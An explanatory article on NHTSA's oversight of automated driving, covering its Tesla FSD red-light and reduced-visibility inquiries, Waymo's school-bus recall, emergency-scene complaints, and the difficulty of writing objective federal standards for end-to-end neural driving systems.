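Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 in the visibility case. Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* that if the agency finds a defect and the company refuses to recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall.

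An investigation can also start without a crash. In September 2026, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA, submitting three videos and alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) opens a review of whether to grant the petition. Such petitions are useful for end-to-end systems because anyone can see a car speeding past a school without knowing how its network works.

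### Why the crash counts give no crash rate

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance systems. Its follow-up with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which companies do not have to report. If driverless cars covered 100 million miles in those six and a half months, 517 crashes would be a rate of 5.2 per million miles, but if they covered 200 million, it would be 2.6.

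The two counts are not comparable with each other either, because operators of driverless cars have to report milder crashes than makers of driver assistance systems do, and people drive far more miles with driver assistance. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of several types of crash that had seldom led to any follow-up, so later counts are not comparable with earlier ones, and a fall in the total could come entirely from the new rules.

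A crash report also does not establish that the system caused the crash. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

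The order still serves its stated purpose of helping NHTSA find cases worth investigating. Several similar crashes at one junction are a good reason to investigate even if nobody knows the crash rate.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) is an inquiry covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It cites 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The two most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights and moved into oncoming lanes.

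In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. In at least some incidents, the car had first stopped completely. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

A fault that recurs in one place is easy to confirm but also easy to fix too narrowly. NHTSA does not describe what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected its map or trained the network on recordings from Joppa, the cars might now stop there but still misread similar lights elsewhere. Testers would have to try other junctions with the same arrangement of lights to find out.

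Because FSD is a level 2 system, NHTSA also has to consider the driver, and is asking whether some manoeuvres are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and brake. If the car sets off from a red light at 2 m/s², it will have moved just over 2 metres in that time, and the driver can usually stop it before it reaches crossing traffic. If the car moves sideways towards the oncoming lane at 1.2 m/s, it will be 1.8 metres off course before the driver reacts, which may be too late.

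By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on and off, every relevant software change, and a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must include how the system classified the traffic light and what it planned to do. This could help investigators tell whether the system misread the light or made a bad decision, although in a jointly trained network the recorded classification may not have determined the path.

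Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's questions. In January, it said it still had to check 8,313 records by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's notice of an extension (2026). NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes and until 17 April to finish its account of the crashes. Since then, there has been no public sign that NHTSA has upgraded or closed the inquiry.

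### Glare, fog and dust

The older inquiry concerns what happens when Tesla's cameras have poor visibility. FSD has a function meant to detect this and warn the driver. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

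Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash in June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection function the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Even if the update prevents a third of such crashes, it would take a long time to detect the improvement from crash counts. Over a distance in which the old software would average nine crashes, the updated software would average six. But an update that changed nothing would also produce six or fewer crashes about 21% of the time. The true numbers may be higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data labeling prevented it from consistently finding all such crashes. NHTSA (2026) has added six more recent incidents to its analysis.

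In July 2026, the agency asked for evidence that does not depend on waiting for crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is the most detailed public example of an American regulator examining a learned component. It asks for:

- the size of the training, validation and test datasets, and how many examples contain fog, glare or dust
- ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that should trigger the function
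- the number of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms
- any increase in missed detections after Tesla reduced false braking
- what Tesla means by "regressions", a term it uses in its internal documents to measure performance
- the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each change

Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's questions. NHTSA can ask for counts of missed detections and false alarms because the function only has to judge whether the camera can see well enough, and that judgment is either right or wrong. There is no equivalent count for an end-to-end network that chooses a path through a junction, because many paths are acceptable and nobody has a full list of junctions on which to test it.

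NHTSA also defines the alleged defect narrowly, as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. A recall could therefore correct the defect by warning drivers earlier, even if the network remained just as likely to miss a car in glare. That remedy would depend on drivers noticing the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so the same repair would help only if the car also slowed down or stopped safely.

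### What a recall repairs in a retrained network

In a recall, the manufacturer has to notify owners and provide a free remedy, which for driving software is usually an update that the car downloads. If the fault is a wrong number in a hand-written rule, engineers can correct it and check that the rule now works. To fix a fault in what a network has learned, they retrain the network, which may change how it behaves in any situation, and the next round of training could bring the old fault back.

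Such a repair can be hard, as Waymo found with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus stops and flashes its red lights. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because the cars could drive past such buses. It had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin reported at least five more illegal passes after that update. The district reported further passes in January, after the recall. Several attempts did not fully correct the behaviour, even though the rule is simple to state and violations are easy to see on video.

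NHTSA does not normally approve a software remedy before the company installs it. If crashes continue, the agency can open another investigation into whether the recall worked, as it did in 2024 after Tesla's recall of Autopilot.

A track test would rarely reveal whether a recall had fixed a rare fault. Suppose the old network drove through one red light in every 100,000. If an inspector tested it at 1,000 red lights, it would have a 99% chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the new network fails no more than once in a million red lights, the company would need to test it at about 3 million red lights without a violation.

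A fleet of 300,000 cars that each stop at ten red lights a day would reach that number in one day. But somebody has to count the violations, and a car that mistakes a red light for green will not record the violation. Some owners told NHTSA that their Teslas had displayed the wrong colour. The company would need an independent check, such as people reviewing a random sample of the recordings or a separate system that reads the lights.

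The company should also keep the situations that led to a recall in its tests for every later release. NHTSA's question about regressions could help it find out whether Tesla does this. A recall notice that listed those tests and their results would be more informative than one with only a statement that the new software corrects the problem.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a fault that seldom appears in crash statistics. His letter describes "a clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the letter names no company, but that its details point towards Waymo, which has the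 largest fleet.

Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. In that standard's terms, he classed emergency scenes as known hazards rather than rare "edge cases", so a developer can no longer claim that nobody foresaw them.

Fischer points out that the letter is a call to action and sets no performance standard. Morrison asked developers to present solutions at meetings that month and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. Tests cannot cover every emergency scene a network has to recognise, because vehicles, smoke, hand signals and hoses can combine in too many ways.

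A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would avoid part of that problem by letting officials order driverless cars to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours. Operators would have two minutes to comply, and inspectors could test whether they did without knowing anything about the neural network. In the first minutes of an emergency, before anyone has sent an order, the cars would still need to recognise the scene themselves.

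### Writing a standard for driving

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun developing performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards. Sidley reported four months later that NHTSA had not yet proposed a rule. NHTSA expects to choose a set of driving skills and assess each with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It had withdrawn an earlier proposal, AV STEP, for a national programme to evaluate vehicles with automated driving systems.

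Federal law requires standards to be objective because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and have to know in advance what counts as a pass. This works well for brakes. But if a standard for a learned system listed 40 exact scenarios, developers would also know what to train for, as they might with China's uniform test scenarios.

NHTSA could instead set ranges, such as requiring a car to stop for a pedestrian at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h, and let inspectors choose the speed on the day of the test. But the manufacturer would then have to certify that the car passes at every speed in the range. The developer of an end-to-end system cannot prove this by testing only some speeds, because the system could still fail at speeds between them. MILE, for example, crashed while merging within a narrow band of distances.

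Repeatability is also a problem, because an end-to-end system may pass a test once and fail it the next time. A standard could set a statistical pass mark, but 300 random runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

A safety case could cover much more, but whether it passes depends on the assessor's judgement. A manufacturer could not know in advance that it would pass, so a requirement for a convincing safety case would be hard to write as an objective standard. The United States voted for the UN's global regulation, which requires a safety case, but can still decline to adopt the regulation if it gives written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

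Congress could change the law. The *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would add a section on safety standards for automated driving. A more modest step would require each developer to write a safety case and let NHTSA read it, without making approval depend on it. Investigators could then compare what happened in a crash with what the company had claimed.

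NHTSA is still researching objective ways to choose test scenarios, the use of simulation, and methods for validating AI, according to its March 2026 report to Congress (NHTSA, 2026). Its component research divides automated driving into perception, planning and control, which fits a modular system better than a single network. The agency has also started a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium to help develop a national standard.

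In the meantime, it is revising its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. The topics include emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and what happens after a crash. The public can comment until July 2027. It can use guidance to ask companies for a safety case or a management system without meeting the legal test for a standard, but companies are free to ignore the request.

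### For and against acting after release

The best argument for the American approach is that nobody can show before release that tests cover every situation a car will encounter. Some faults will appear only in use, so every country needs a way to find and correct them. Defect law also applies to any design, including those regulators did not anticipate, and a company cannot train its driving system to satisfy defect law as it could train it to pass a published test.

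Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's human benchmark is right, a rule keeping its cars off the road until someone proved them safe would have led to about 840 more injury crashes by June 2026. But nobody could have known this in advance, and the absence of such a rule also allowed Cruise to operate until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

The main objection is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a network has a fault that causes one crash every 20 million miles, and that NHTSA needs nine crashes, as many as it had identified when it upgraded the visibility inquiry. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month would reach nine in about 11 months. A fleet ten times as large would take about a month, but nine crashes would still have happened. With the smaller fleet, a company that retrains its network every month would have replaced it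 ten times by then, so investigators would be studying software no longer in use.

Investigations are also slow, and they depend on what companies record and hand over. Three years after the fatal crash in the visibility inquiry, NHTSA has neither closed the case nor announced a recall. It can fine a company that fails to answer its questions up to $27,874 per violation per day. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which may not deter a large carmaker.

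Checking before release also has weaknesses, as the Dutch approval of Tesla's system shows, but no other kind of check can prevent the first crash. A regulator could at least require each release to pass simple tests for known hazards, such as red lights, school buses and emergency scenes, before it reaches the public. These tests would not reveal unknown faults, and developers would train their systems to pass them, but a car that still fails after that training should not be on the road.

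NHTSA could also make the crash reports it already collects more useful by requiring companies to report the miles driven on each software release. It could include this requirement in the rule it is drafting to make the crash-reporting order permanent. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every operator, and NHTSA might notice a bad update before it caused many crashes.
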